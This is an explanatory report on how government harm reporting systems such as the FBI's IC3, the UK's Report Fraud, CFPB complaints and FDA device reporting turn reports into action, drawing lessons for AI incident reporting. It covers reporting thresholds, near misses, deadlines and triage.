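# What makes harm reporting systems lead to action, with lessons for AI incident reporting

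## Three reporting systems and the path from report to action

A harm reporting system is a channel through which people or companies tell a public authority that something has hurt, cheated or endangered someone. Governments run many of these systems, covering problems such as online fraud, wrong bank charges, faulty heart valves, pesticide poisonings and aircraft that hit birds. A report is the notice itself, whether a consumer writes it as a complaint or a company files it because a law requires it, and the reporter is whoever sends it. Follow-through is anything the authority or the company then does because of the report, such as refunding money, recalling a product or prosecuting a culprit, and most reports lead to none.

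The usual argument for harm reporting systems is that prevention sometimes fails. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even a perfectly designed AI safety policy will fail to prevent some serious harms, so a government needs to know what goes wrong once people are using the product. They add that regulators could often deal with those harms under powers they already have, and that a review of those powers would show where the gaps are. A government can collect reports without being able to act on them.

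Some reports describe events in which nobody was hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it. An incident that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss, such as a drug pump stopping while a nurse happens to be watching. A near miss can expose the same fault that later kills someone.

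### Learning and accountability

Authorities collect reports for two purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means working out why a harm happened in order to prevent the next one. Accountability means penalizing or prosecuting whoever caused the harm, or forcing them to make corrections.

A single system could in theory do both, but Wei and Heim, who compared reporting in nine US fields from nuclear power to healthcare, found that few do, because the two purposes tend to call for opposite designs. Suppose a pilot makes a mistake that nobody else notices. An authority that wants to learn from the mistake has to let the pilot admit it without much penalty. If the same authority also hands out fines, the pilot keeps quiet and the authority learns nothing. Wei and Heim recommend separate systems, with a voluntary channel for industry staff, as in US aviation, and another through which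 citizens can report harm and trigger a regulator's audit. A safe harbour can also ease the conflict. This is a legal promise, within stated limits, not to use an honest and timely report to punish the person who made it.

The conflict is strongest when the reporter is also the party at fault. A manufacturer that reports a death linked to its own product gives evidence to its regulator, whereas a fraud victim reports someone else and loses nothing if the police make an arrest. The systems below include both kinds of reporter.

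### Cybercrime portals

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the FBI's web portal for reporting crimes committed using the internet. It opened in May 2000 and has since received over 10 million complaints, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People in any country may file if they believe such a crime has affected them, and they may also file for someone else. Filing is voluntary, though a knowingly false statement can bring a fine or prison. The form covers what the victim lost, when the payment was sent, which account received it, and what the victim knows about the culprit. The FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that IC3 takes no attachments. Victims keep their own evidence in case an investigator asks for it.

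Analysts then review the complaint, label it with a crime type and a loss, and pass it to law enforcement agencies where they think it appropriate. IC3's part usually ends there, because it does not investigate. The agency that receives the complaint decides whether to do so, and the FBI advises anyone with an urgent case to contact local police directly. The FBI also tells victims on its *Resources* page that it cannot investigate every complaint. People who file complaints get almost no feedback afterward: "You will not hear from the IC3." IC3 has few powers of its own, although the FBI has many. The main exception is a small IC3 team that asks banks to freeze stolen payments.

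In 2025 IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints, which described losses of $20.877 billion.

The British counterpart has a similar structure but a worse record. Action Fraud was the national portal until 4 December 2025, when the City of London Police replaced it with Report Fraud. In 2022 a parliamentary committee described Action Fraud as a "black hole" for victims' reports, the law firm Hogan Lovells noted at the changeover. The new service has a contact centre with an online reporting tool, an analysis service open to all police forces, and a team that supports victims, according to the Gwent Police and Crime Commissioner's *New Report Fraud service launched to tackle cyber crime and fraud* (2025). It serves victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

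Gwent Police, a force in south Wales, describe how reports were handled under Action Fraud. Staff first checked each report against the Home Office Counting Rules, the standards by which British police record crimes. Analysts then looked for links with reports from other parts of the country. The next step was triage, which sorts reports by urgency and importance so that each reaches whoever can act on it. Experienced reviewers assessed the most serious reports, alone or in linked groups, and only cases that would give a police force definite lines of enquiry went to one.

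Report Fraud divides the work in the same way. According to its *Victim resources* page, it has no power to investigate, so its experts decide whether a report contains enough information to send to a police force that does. They may not send a report on if the suspect is abroad or there is too little information, but analysts may still use it to get a scammer's phone number, website or bank account shut down. The service does not help victims recover money.

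A yearly total for the UK is hard to give. Action Fraud recorded 299,046 fraud offences and 55,576 computer misuse offences (such as hacking and viruses) in the year to March 2025, a total of 354,622, according to the Office for National Statistics. The number of reports was higher, because some never became recorded crimes. Detective Superintendent Carly Humphreys of the City of London Police gave a figure of 147,481 reports for April to June 2025 alone, of which 46,620 were "information reports" and the rest crime reports. The following year's figures span the old and new reporting systems. For the year to March 2026, The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* gives 64,608 reports of crimes that depend on computer networks and, separately, £3.2 billion in reported fraud losses. The Office for National Statistics left recorded fraud out of one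 of its bulletins while the police aligned the old data with the new.

### The CFPB complaint system

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the US federal regulator for consumer loans, bank accounts, payment cards and credit reports. Unlike the crime portals, the CFPB's first step after receiving a complaint is to send it to the company the consumer is complaining about.

Someone who finds a stranger's debt on their credit report can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) through a web form, naming the company, describing the error and saying what would put it right. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 in harder cases. The company tells the consumer and the CFPB whether it is paying money, making some other correction or only offering an explanation. The CFPB also publishes many complaints in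 a public database, without the consumer's name.

Complaining is voluntary, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the CFPB, requires the large banks under the bureau's supervision to respond in good time. The CFPB can examine a company's books and practices, demand documents, and bring enforcement cases that end in civil penalties and refunds for whole groups of customers. It does not judge individual disputes and cannot order a refund just because one complaint looks justified. A complaint can therefore lead to action in two ways. The company may give in, or CFPB staff may spot a signal, a pattern across many reports that suggests a common cause, and open an investigation that no single complaint would have justified.

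The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). The agency links the increase to credit repair firms and social media influencers.

### FDA device reports and MAUDE

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) legally requires medical device manufacturers and importers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, so the duty extends to near misses. Hospitals and nursing homes have narrower duties, while doctors, patients and relatives can report voluntarily through a programme called MedWatch. Whether an event meets the reporting threshold, the legal test for when it must be reported, depends partly on the manufacturer's judgement of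 its own product.

The reports go to the FDA, which says it receives more than two million device reports a year. It puts most of them in a searchable public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). FDA staff review the reports for signs of safety problems. If they find one, they can question the manufacturer, inspect its factory, send a warning letter, or ask a court to seize products or halt production. The FDA can also order a recall when a device is likely to cause serious harm or death, although companies begin most recalls themselves.

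| System | Who reports | Compulsory? | Who receives the report | What the receiver can do | Yearly volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC3 (US) | Victims, or others for them | No | FBI analysts | Refer cases and ask banks to freeze payments; FBI agents and other agencies investigate | 1,008,597 complaints (2025) |
| Action Fraud, now Report Fraud (UK) | Victims, including businesses | No | City of London Police analysts | Refer cases and disrupt scammers' accounts and websites; police forces investigate | 354,622 recorded offences (year to March 2025) |
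| CFPB complaints (US) | Consumers | No, but large banks must respond | CFPB, then the company | Examine companies and bring cases for refunds and penalties | 6.6 million complaints (2025) |
| FDA device reports (US) | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals; also patients and doctors | Yes for companies and hospitals, no for individuals | FDA | Inspect, warn, go to court, order some recalls | Over 2 million reports |

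The three systems can't be ranked by volume, because a recorded offence, a complaint and a device report are different units. The column on powers matters more. A crime portal receives reports about strangers who are probably hiding and may be in another country, and it has to persuade another body to look for them. The CFPB and the FDA receive reports about companies that they can locate and already have authority over. An AI developer that must report its own incidents is in much the same position as a device manufacturer, which is one reason to study device reporting closely even though the crime portals have more striking numbers.

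### From harm to follow-through

Between a harm and any follow-through there are several places for a case to drop out. Somebody has to notice the harm and report it. The report has to be usable, which means it holds enough for someone to act on, such as an account number or a device model. A competent person has to review it. And then somebody has to do something. The number of actions is a product:

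actions = harms × share reported × share usable × share reviewed × share acted on

The table below uses invented figures to show how the rates at each link multiply. Each percentage is a share of the row above it. In the second column, the authority has doubled the reporting rate with a publicity campaign, but it employs the same reviewers, who can still read only 360 reports.

| Stage (invented figures) | Before | Reporting doubled |
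|---|---|---|
| Harms | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports | 2,000 (20%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Usable reports | 1,200 (60%) | 2,400 (60%) |
| Reviewed | 360 (30%) | 360 (15%) |
| Acted on | 36 (10%) | 36 (10%) |

Before the campaign, 36 of 10,000 harms lead to action, or 0.36%, although no single step looks scandalous. After the campaign, about 36 still do. If reviewers take reports in no particular order, the 360 they read are a random sample of the usable ones, and about a tenth of them will merit action. Once there are more usable reports than reviewers can read, the reporting rate no longer affects the expected number of actions, which equals reviewing capacity times the share of reviewed reports that lead to action.

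The campaign did change the backlog. Before it, 120 of the usable reports would have led to action if someone had read them, and 84 of those went unread. Afterwards there were 240 such reports, and 204 went unread. The campaign brought in valuable information, but the authority had no means of finding it. Doubling the number of reviewers would have produced 72 actions without the campaign, provided that investigators could take on the extra cases.

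The example makes two assumptions that may not hold in real systems. It assumes that the extra reports are as good as the old ones, but they may well be worse if the campaign draws in people with weaker cases. It also assumes that each report stands alone. When analysts link reports, as Gwent Police describe, a fifth complaint about one bank account can turn four hopeless files into a case, so extra reports can add value that the multiplication doesn't count. This matters most for learning, where the aim is to see patterns and individual reports don't each need an outcome.

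The first link, the share of incidents that get reported, varies widely. The Office for National Statistics estimated from its household survey that there were 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. Action Fraud recorded 299,046 offences, which suggests a reporting rate of about 7%. The comparison is rough because the survey leaves out businesses and Action Fraud did not. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite a 2015 estimate by Dolbeer that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Airline and airport staff report collisions as part of their work, through a central system and at least ten others, whereas someone who has lost £80 to a fake ticket seller has less reason to report it.

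### What counts as action, and what a count of reports measures

An action is a change in the situation of a victim, a culprit or a product that happens because of a report. Examples are refunds, frozen payments, recalls, repairs, penalties, prosecutions and shutting down a scammer's phone number. Acknowledging a report, forwarding it to another agency or adding it to a yearly total doesn't count. Public warnings are a borderline case, because a warning can lead people to stop using a faulty device, but an authority can also issue many warnings without checking whether anyone heeded them.

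It is difficult to show that something happened because of a report. The Office for National Statistics estimates that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of the frauds in that same survey year. Action Fraud recorded about a seventh of that number of fraud offences in total, so most of those refunds must have happened without it. A government that listed them as results of its reporting system would be crediting the system with work done by others.

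Authorities nonetheless like to publish the number of reports they receive, because reports are easy to count and the total usually goes up. British figures show that this total can move in the opposite direction to survey estimates of the same crime. Between the years to March 2024 and March 2025, survey estimates of fraud rose by 31%, while the fraud offences that Action Fraud recorded fell by 4%. Over the same period, the survey estimate of computer misuse fell by 32%, while Action Fraud's count rose by 36%. The Office for National Statistics warns against using these counts as a guide to volume or trends, because so many victims never report.

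Changing the reporting form can by itself change the number of reports. The Record reports that the number of people in Britain who reported losing money to a hacked account rose from 226 to 2,325 in a year, and that 92% of the later reports arrived in the half-year that overlapped with the move to Report Fraud. The police attribute part of the rise to better identification and recording. The same doubt applies to counts of reports involving AI. The City of London Police (2026) counted 956 in 2025-26, up from 193, by relying on victims to identify AI as a factor. The FBI counted 22,364 in 2025 by including any complaint that refers to AI. Both counts leave out victims who never realise that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

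A count also gives every report the same weight. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as a legitimate company to get personal or login details, made up 19% of IC3's complaints in 2025 but 1% of the reported losses. Investment fraud made up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. An agency could raise its total by seeking more phishing reports, but it would learn very little about which crimes cause the largest losses. The total also includes some duplicates, because people file more than once and IC3 tells anyone with new information to file a new complaint.

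Counting actions is better if the denominator makes sense. The FBI started the process of freezing a payment in 3,900 cases in 2025, just under four for every thousand complaints. This low ratio doesn't mean the FBI failed in all the other cases, because many complaints involve no payment and others arrive long after the money has gone. The useful denominator would be the number of complaints that arrived while a bank could still have stopped the money.

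## Deciding what must be reported, by whom and how fast

Fraud victims can choose whether and when to report, but companies covered by a reporting law have less choice. The law specifies who must report, which events count, how certain the reporter must be, how soon the first report is due and what information can be sent later. The FDA's rule on medical devices covers all of this in detail, so it is the main example below.

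### Who must report

The FDA places the heaviest duty on manufacturers and makes others keep them informed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a hospital or nursing home that learns a device may have contributed to a death must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. For a serious injury, it only has to tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to both, and malfunctions to the manufacturer alone. Distributors don't have to report anything, but they must keep records of complaints for FDA staff to inspect.

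The drawback is that the FDA gets most of its information from the companies with the most to lose. Manufacturers send over 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). The law compensates a little by treating a manufacturer as "aware" of an event when any of its employees is, so the reporting deadline starts even if a surgeon has only mentioned a death to a sales representative. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) advises companies to tell all employees, including sales, legal and installation staff, to pass on such news at once.

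Reports from health workers and consumers can't simply replace reports from manufacturers. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one. The two averages come from different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so they can't be combined into a reporting rate, but clearly many professionals who see a problem never report one.

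Consumers mostly complain to whoever sold them the product. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported product problems, in which 81% had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency (some evidently went to more than one). A law that requires only manufacturers to report therefore misses many complaints, unless retailers pass them on.

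US aviation deals with this by taking reports of the same event from several people. Its estimated 91% reporting rate for wildlife collisions depends on many channels. Wei and Heim show that employees of the Air Traffic Organization, the arm of the Federal Aviation Administration that runs air traffic control, supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that somebody else had already filed. Discarding those additional reports as duplicates would lose half of what these employees contribute.

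Wei and Heim describe a similar result from an emergency department study, in which staff reports identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers helped to find others.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends the same approach for AI in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Its proposed system would combine a legal duty on companies to report with voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and an open channel for the public. CSET concluded from US healthcare that relying on voluntary reports misses incidents and produces data that analysts can't compare. With several channels, though, reporters may not know which to use. One remedy is a single place to report, like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and sends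 each to the right agency.

### Which events count

Lawmakers can define a reportable event by its outcome or by its cause. The FDA's rules for medical devices rely mostly on the outcome. Any death counts if the device may have been a factor. So does a serious injury, meaning one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The device doesn't have to break, since poor design, a misleading label and user error also count as contributing to harm.

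The reporting rules cover user error because, in the FDA's view, users' mistakes often point to a confusing label or control panel. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid reporting a death by blaming the nurse. If user error was the only problem and nobody died or was seriously injured, the manufacturer can keep the case in its own files instead of reporting it.

Car makers have exploited a vaguer test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can investigate and recall vehicles that have a "safety-related defect". *The role of the U.S National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Pecht, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2005) examined how it used that power. According to Wei and Heim's summary of the findings, it was unclear which documents about defects manufacturers had to hand over, and the companies took advantage of this. They denied that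 defects existed, answered requests for information in misleading and confusing language, and denied that the problems NHTSA had identified were related to safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for those same problems.

These companies were answering investigators rather than filing incident reports, and the research is two decades old, but it exposes a weakness that a reporting law would share. Lawyers can argue for years about whether a fault is a "defect" and whether it is "safety-related", while it is much harder to dispute that a driver died. An outcome test still leaves room for dispute over the product's role in the death, so the required level of certainty matters a great deal.

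### Near misses

Requiring reports only when someone is harmed would leave out near misses, so the FDA also makes manufacturers report malfunctions that could kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). This duty is stronger than usual, since Wei and Heim report that most near-miss reporting is voluntary.

The main argument for collecting near misses is that they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. An authority that waits for deaths will therefore have few cases to learn from, and will learn from each only after someone has died. Wei and Heim also cite work from 1999 which found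 that reducing near misses can reduce harm. The frequency figures don't prove that, because a common event can be a poor guide to a rare one if the two have different causes.

The first objection to requiring near-miss reports is that they would overload the authority. By the highest estimate, an authority that now receives 1,000 reports of harm could receive 300,000 more if it required every near miss to be reported, and its reviewers could overlook reports of deaths. In device reporting, malfunctions already outnumber deaths and injuries, making up 65% of the 4.4 million manufacturer reports in a recent study of MAUDE, described below.

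Cost is a related complaint, since a manufacturer has to investigate every event it reports. Companies also worry about litigation, because if a pump kills a patient, a written record that it nearly killed an earlier one is very useful to the family's lawyer.

Lawmakers can reduce the reporting load by narrowing the duty to report, as the FDA does by considering what would happen if the fault recurred, and leaving lesser near misses to a voluntary channel. They can also let companies send summaries. In 2007 Congress provided for quarterly summaries of malfunctions in lower-risk devices, but the FDA still required individual reports in 2016 while it worked out the details. A voluntary summary programme followed in 2018. Manufacturers' reporting then rose, peaking at 3,135,501 events in 2022, according to *Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database*. The rise may have had other causes,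 but making reports easier to send is unlikely to reduce their number.

The FDA addresses litigation risk by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event, and that the company may deny it. This gives companies little protection, because the report still exists and the FDA may release it. A safe harbour can offer more protection.

The risk of overload is a good reason not to require reports of every near miss, but it is a weak objection to a duty limited to faults that could kill next time. A regulator that never heard about those faults would be relying on luck to prevent deaths.

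### How certain the reporter must be

A company that has to prove its product caused a death before reporting it will report late and may avoid investigating closely. The FDA therefore requires a medical device manufacturer to report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" the device may have caused or contributed to the harm. That information can be a professional opinion, so one doctor's well-founded suspicion may be enough.

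The company can still decide not to report an event, but only if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a physician, nurse or biomedical engineer, has information from which they could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. The company must keep that information and a record of its deliberations for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and FDA inspectors can read and copy the file. Failing to submit a required report is a prohibited act under US law, so a careless decision carries some risk even if nobody outside the company knew of the event at the time.

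Recording why someone decided not to report seems better than either banning discretion or trusting it completely. Some evidence from another field supports this.

### What US data breach laws achieved

Between 2003 and 2018 all fifty US states passed laws requiring organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The laws differed and states kept amending them, so researchers can compare different wordings. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) does this using identity theft reports per 100,000 people in each state from 2000 to 2020, with figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

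Kesari illustrates the basic logic with two states. Colorado adopted a breach law, and between 2006 and 2007 its rate fell from 92.5 to 89 reports per 100,000 people. In New Mexico, which had no such law, the rate rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's rate would otherwise have risen by the same 4.5, the law reduced it by a total of 8 reports per 100,000 people, combining the 3.5 fall with the 4.5 rise it prevented.

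But New Mexico may be a poor comparison for Colorado. Kesari therefore used staggered adoption synthetic control, which compares Colorado with a weighted average of states without the provision. The weights make the average track Colorado as closely as possible before the law, and any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Kesari did this for each adopting state, allowing for their different start dates, and averaged the results.

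| Provision in state law | Change in identity theft reports | Change per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.55% | −4.50 |
| Duty to notify a state regulator, usually the attorney general | −9.58% | −10.67 |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% | −10.43 |
| Fixed time limit for notification | −9.32% | −7.88 |
| Duty covers encrypted data stolen along with its key | −11.46% | −15.65 |
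| Consumers may sue | −3.40% | −3.66 |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.91% | +5.15 |

(Wei and Heim give 10.1% for notifying regulators and 13.1% for the encryption provision. The table uses Kesari's published main results.)

The encryption result shows how much a gap in a reporting threshold can matter. Most states exempted encrypted data, because a thief can't read it. Many of their laws didn't say what should happen if the thief took the key as well, and Kesari infers that some organisations used the omission to stay silent. States that closed the gap had 11.46% fewer identity theft reports than the method predicted they would have had without the change. More disclosure may not be the only reason, since California's legislators expected their amendment to work mainly by persuading organisations to start encrypting data.

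The last row is more surprising, since a stricter duty was associated with more identity theft reports. Kesari suggests that an organisation usually has to investigate a breach before it can claim the low-risk exemption, and that the preparation this takes may improve its security. New Jersey, for example, requires the organisation to record its decision in writing and keep the record for five years. Without an exemption, organisations have less reason to investigate. Alternatively, extra warning letters may simply have led more people to report identity theft, though Kesari sees little evidence of this.

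The method can show that reports fell in states with a provision compared with a plausible estimate of what would have happened without it. It can't rule out that those states changed something else at the same time, because the laws weren't assigned at random. It also measures reports of identity theft rather than identity theft itself, and there were few years of data before the early laws. A national company may apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would hide some of the effect.

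The size of Kesari's regulator result depends on which states are included. It shrinks to 5.97% without the states that the artificial versions matched badly, and to 8.42% without extreme cases such as Arizona, where the estimated fall was more than 100 reports per 100,000 people. In 500 simulations that assigned laws to states at random, most of the effects were smaller than the real estimate.

Other researchers disagree about several of the provisions. Sullivan and Maniff, using a different method and data up to 2015, found that time limits and encryption rules were associated with more identity theft, the opposite of Kesari's result. Like Kesari, they found that requirements to notify regulators were associated with less. Greenwood and Vaaler found that breach laws as a whole affected neither the number of breaches nor identity theft reports. The regulator provision is therefore the safest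 of Kesari's findings to rely on, with an effect of perhaps 6% to 10%.

Kesari can't say why notifying regulators works. Companies may improve their security to avoid an investigation, or regulators may be better than companies at reaching the people affected. Notifying credit agencies was followed by a similar fall, so it may help to send reports to someone who can act on them.

### How soon the first report is due

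The FDA sets different deadlines according to who is reporting and how urgent the danger is.

| Reporter | Event | Goes to | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Reportable event that needs a remedy to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 work days |
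| Manufacturer | Reportable event of a kind the FDA has asked about in writing | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 work days |

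Suppose a patient dies on Monday 2 March 2026 after a drug pump stops, and the hospital's nurses suspect the pump that day. The hospital has until 16 March to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. On 4 March a nurse mentions the death to one of the manufacturer's sales staff, which gives the manufacturer until 3 April to file its own report. Then on 10 March the manufacturer's head of engineering realises from several months of complaints that the batteries are failing and that the company must replace them to protect other patients. That brings the manufacturer's deadline forward to 17 March.

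The shorter deadline can apply without a new death, because an analysis of trends can be enough to show that a remedy is needed, according to the eCFR's section on five-day reports. The FDA can also impose the deadline by written request. The manufacturer must then report every later event of the type named in the request within five work days, for as long as the request specifies.

Manufacturers still send many reports late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) studied first reports that manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025), the sample contained 13,587 reports of deaths, 1,552,268 of injuries and 2,866,693 of malfunctions. Of these, 71.0% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% after 31 to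 180 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days (HealthDay, 2025). The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

Of the reports, 13.6% are known to have been late. Most of those were more than five months overdue, which seems too long to be explained by an investigation overrunning by a few days. Some headlines put the late share at nearly a third, but that figure includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time.

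Death reports were late less often than injury or malfunction reports. HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* (2025) puts the late reports at about 1,000 deaths, over 198,000 injuries and over 400,000 malfunctions. That works out at roughly 7% of death reports, 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, so the FDA could in principle eliminate more than half of late reporting by pursuing three companies. According to MedTech Dive, Everhart and colleagues recommend warning letters followed by enforcement, and argue that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the FDA will tolerate lateness. They also say the results suggest that reporting on time is feasible.

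Delays in reporting can affect many people. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

The study covers only reports that manufacturers eventually sent, so it misses events they never reported. Stricter deadlines won't reveal those events either. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) therefore calls for active surveillance, in which researchers look for device problems in routine health records instead of waiting for reports.

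### What may follow later

An engineer may need months to find out why a pump stopped, but a hospital using the same model needs a warning straight away. Two-stage reporting can meet both needs. The reporter first sends a short notice of what it already knows, such as the product, the date, the harm and whether the danger continues, and later sends a full account with the cause and the remedy. Wei and Heim suggest this for severe AI incidents, since an early notice lets officials decide whether to respond while the developer investigates. The EU AI Act also allows it.

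Other US laws require a much faster first notice than the device rule. A food company has 24 hours to report a dangerous product through the FDA's Reportable Food Registry, according to the American Pet Products Association's *FDA's Reportable Food Registry*. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure allows 72 hours, while most states that set a fixed limit for data breaches allow 45 to 90 days. Kesari attributes the difference to the laws' purposes, since the infrastructure law is meant to protect national security and the state laws are meant to protect consumers. Kesari only compares states that have a fixed limit with states that require notice "without unreasonable delay", so the results don't show which deadline works best.

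How soon a report arrives also depends on when the deadline starts, so a long deadline that starts early can produce a report sooner than a short one whose start the company controls. The food company's 24 hours begin when it determines that the product is reportable, so a company that takes three weeks to decide can still be on time. The device manufacturer's 30 days begin when an employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event.

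The FDA's device rule also has a second stage, although the first report must already include whatever the manufacturer could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device. If something is missing, the manufacturer must explain why and describe how it tried to find out. It must investigate the cause of every event and send a supplemental report when it obtains information the first one lacked. If it then repairs or withdraws the device to reduce a risk to health, it generally must report that too under a separate rule, the eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*.

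In any two-stage reporting system, the second report may never be filed. A company that has a deadline for the first notice but none for the second can send three vague lines and nothing more. The FDA can write to a manufacturer to request the missing information, giving its reasons and a due date, but someone at the agency first has to read the report and notice what it lacks.

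## Sorting reports when there are too many to read

In 2018 the police unit that analysed British fraud reports had 24 reviewers, and its software selected about 7,000 reports a month for them to read, or 291 each. Some took 20 minutes, while others needed more than two months of enquiries, according to HMICFRS's *Fraud* (2023), the web edition of a 2019 report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales.

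Triage settles which reports those people read, in what order, and what happens to the rest. A full procedure has five steps:

1. Check that the report is complete. The best time to ask for a missing account number or device model is while the reporter is still filling in the form.
2. Merge duplicates, keeping whatever each report adds.
3. Score severity and urgency. Severity is how bad the harm is, and urgency is how soon the chance to limit it will disappear.
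4. Send the report to whoever can act on it, which may mean another agency.
5. Set the rest aside where analysts can still search it, in case a later report links to it.

Suppose three fraud reports arrive on the same morning. A woman sent £9,000 to a scammer an hour ago and has the account number. A man lost £120,000 eight months ago to an overseas company that has since vanished. A student got a suspicious email and lost nothing. The man's loss is the most severe, but the woman's report is the most urgent, because her bank may still be able to stop the payment. The student's report can wait, unless the email lists the same account the woman sent money to.

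### How British police scored fraud reports

Action Fraud passed its reports to the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which the City of London Police also ran. The bureau's software linked reports that shared details such as a bank account number or a suspect's name. It then gave points for information that might lead to a culprit, such as a phone number or vehicle registration. Reports above a certain score went to a reviewer, who decided whether to send them to a police force.

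Separate rules sent reports to manual review, whatever their score, if they involved losses of £100,000 or more (£500 for computer misuse) or particular crimes, such as pension scams.

Scholes (2018) examined both routes for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, in *The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime*. About 44% of the 115,991 crimes reported between April and September 2013 reached a reviewer. Scholes used a sample of over 3,000 reports to trace how they reached a reviewer and what happened next.

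| Route to a reviewer | Share of reviewed reports | Share of these that reviewers sent on for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Score for useful leads | 25% | 56% |
| Manual review rules | 60% | 5% |
| Route unknown | 15% | not given |

Of every 100 reports that reviewers read, 25 came from the scoring, and about 14 of those went on for enforcement. The manual rules supplied 60, and about 3 of those went on for enforcement.

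The comparison is a little unfair because the manual rules were meant to catch serious losses and add to police intelligence, and a large loss doesn't make a culprit easier to find. But if the reviewer is mainly deciding whether police could solve the case, reading 60 reports to find 3 is a poor use of scarce time. The results were worst for hacking and virus reports, which the bureau had put under the manual rules because it had designed the scoring for fraud. Reviewers read 780 of them in the sample and sent on fewer than 1%.

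The scoring also missed good cases. In about 5% of the sample, the reporter had typed a crucial detail, such as an account number, into the free-text box instead of its own field, and the software gave no points for it. A victim who found the number later could only add it as free text, which did not change the score. Call handlers had to accept nearly empty reports, because asking a victim to ring back with the details could count against them in an audit. Reviewers told Scholes that they could have developed some of the low-scoring cases. One team read everything that scored zero or more and built up a considerable backlog.

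By 2018 the bureau was up to three months behind and had raised the score that a report needed for review. HMICFRS found that fraud reports had increased from about 220,000 in 2015-16 to about 270,000 in 2017-18, while the number that reviewers read stayed at around 120,000 and the number they sent to police forces fell from about 50,000 to 40,000. Funding for staff had not grown, so raising the threshold may have been sensible, but it made a victim's chance of a review depend on how many other people had reported.

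Police forces then did their own triage. One force closed 96% of the cases it received in a month without further investigation. Most of the closed cases that inspectors examined contained good evidence, and a few had named suspects. A member of staff told the inspectors, "If there is an excuse not to investigate it, we will use it." By contrast, four of the 11 forces inspected assigned at least 90% of their cases to an investigator. Despite the bureau's careful scoring, a victim's chance of getting an investigation depended heavily on which force received the case.

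In 2021, HMICFRS's *A review of 'Fraud: Time to choose'* found that police and government had carried out 10 of the inspectorate's 16 earlier recommendations. The bureau's new analysis system, introduced in October 2018, was already unfit for purpose, and the police planned to replace it rather than repair it.

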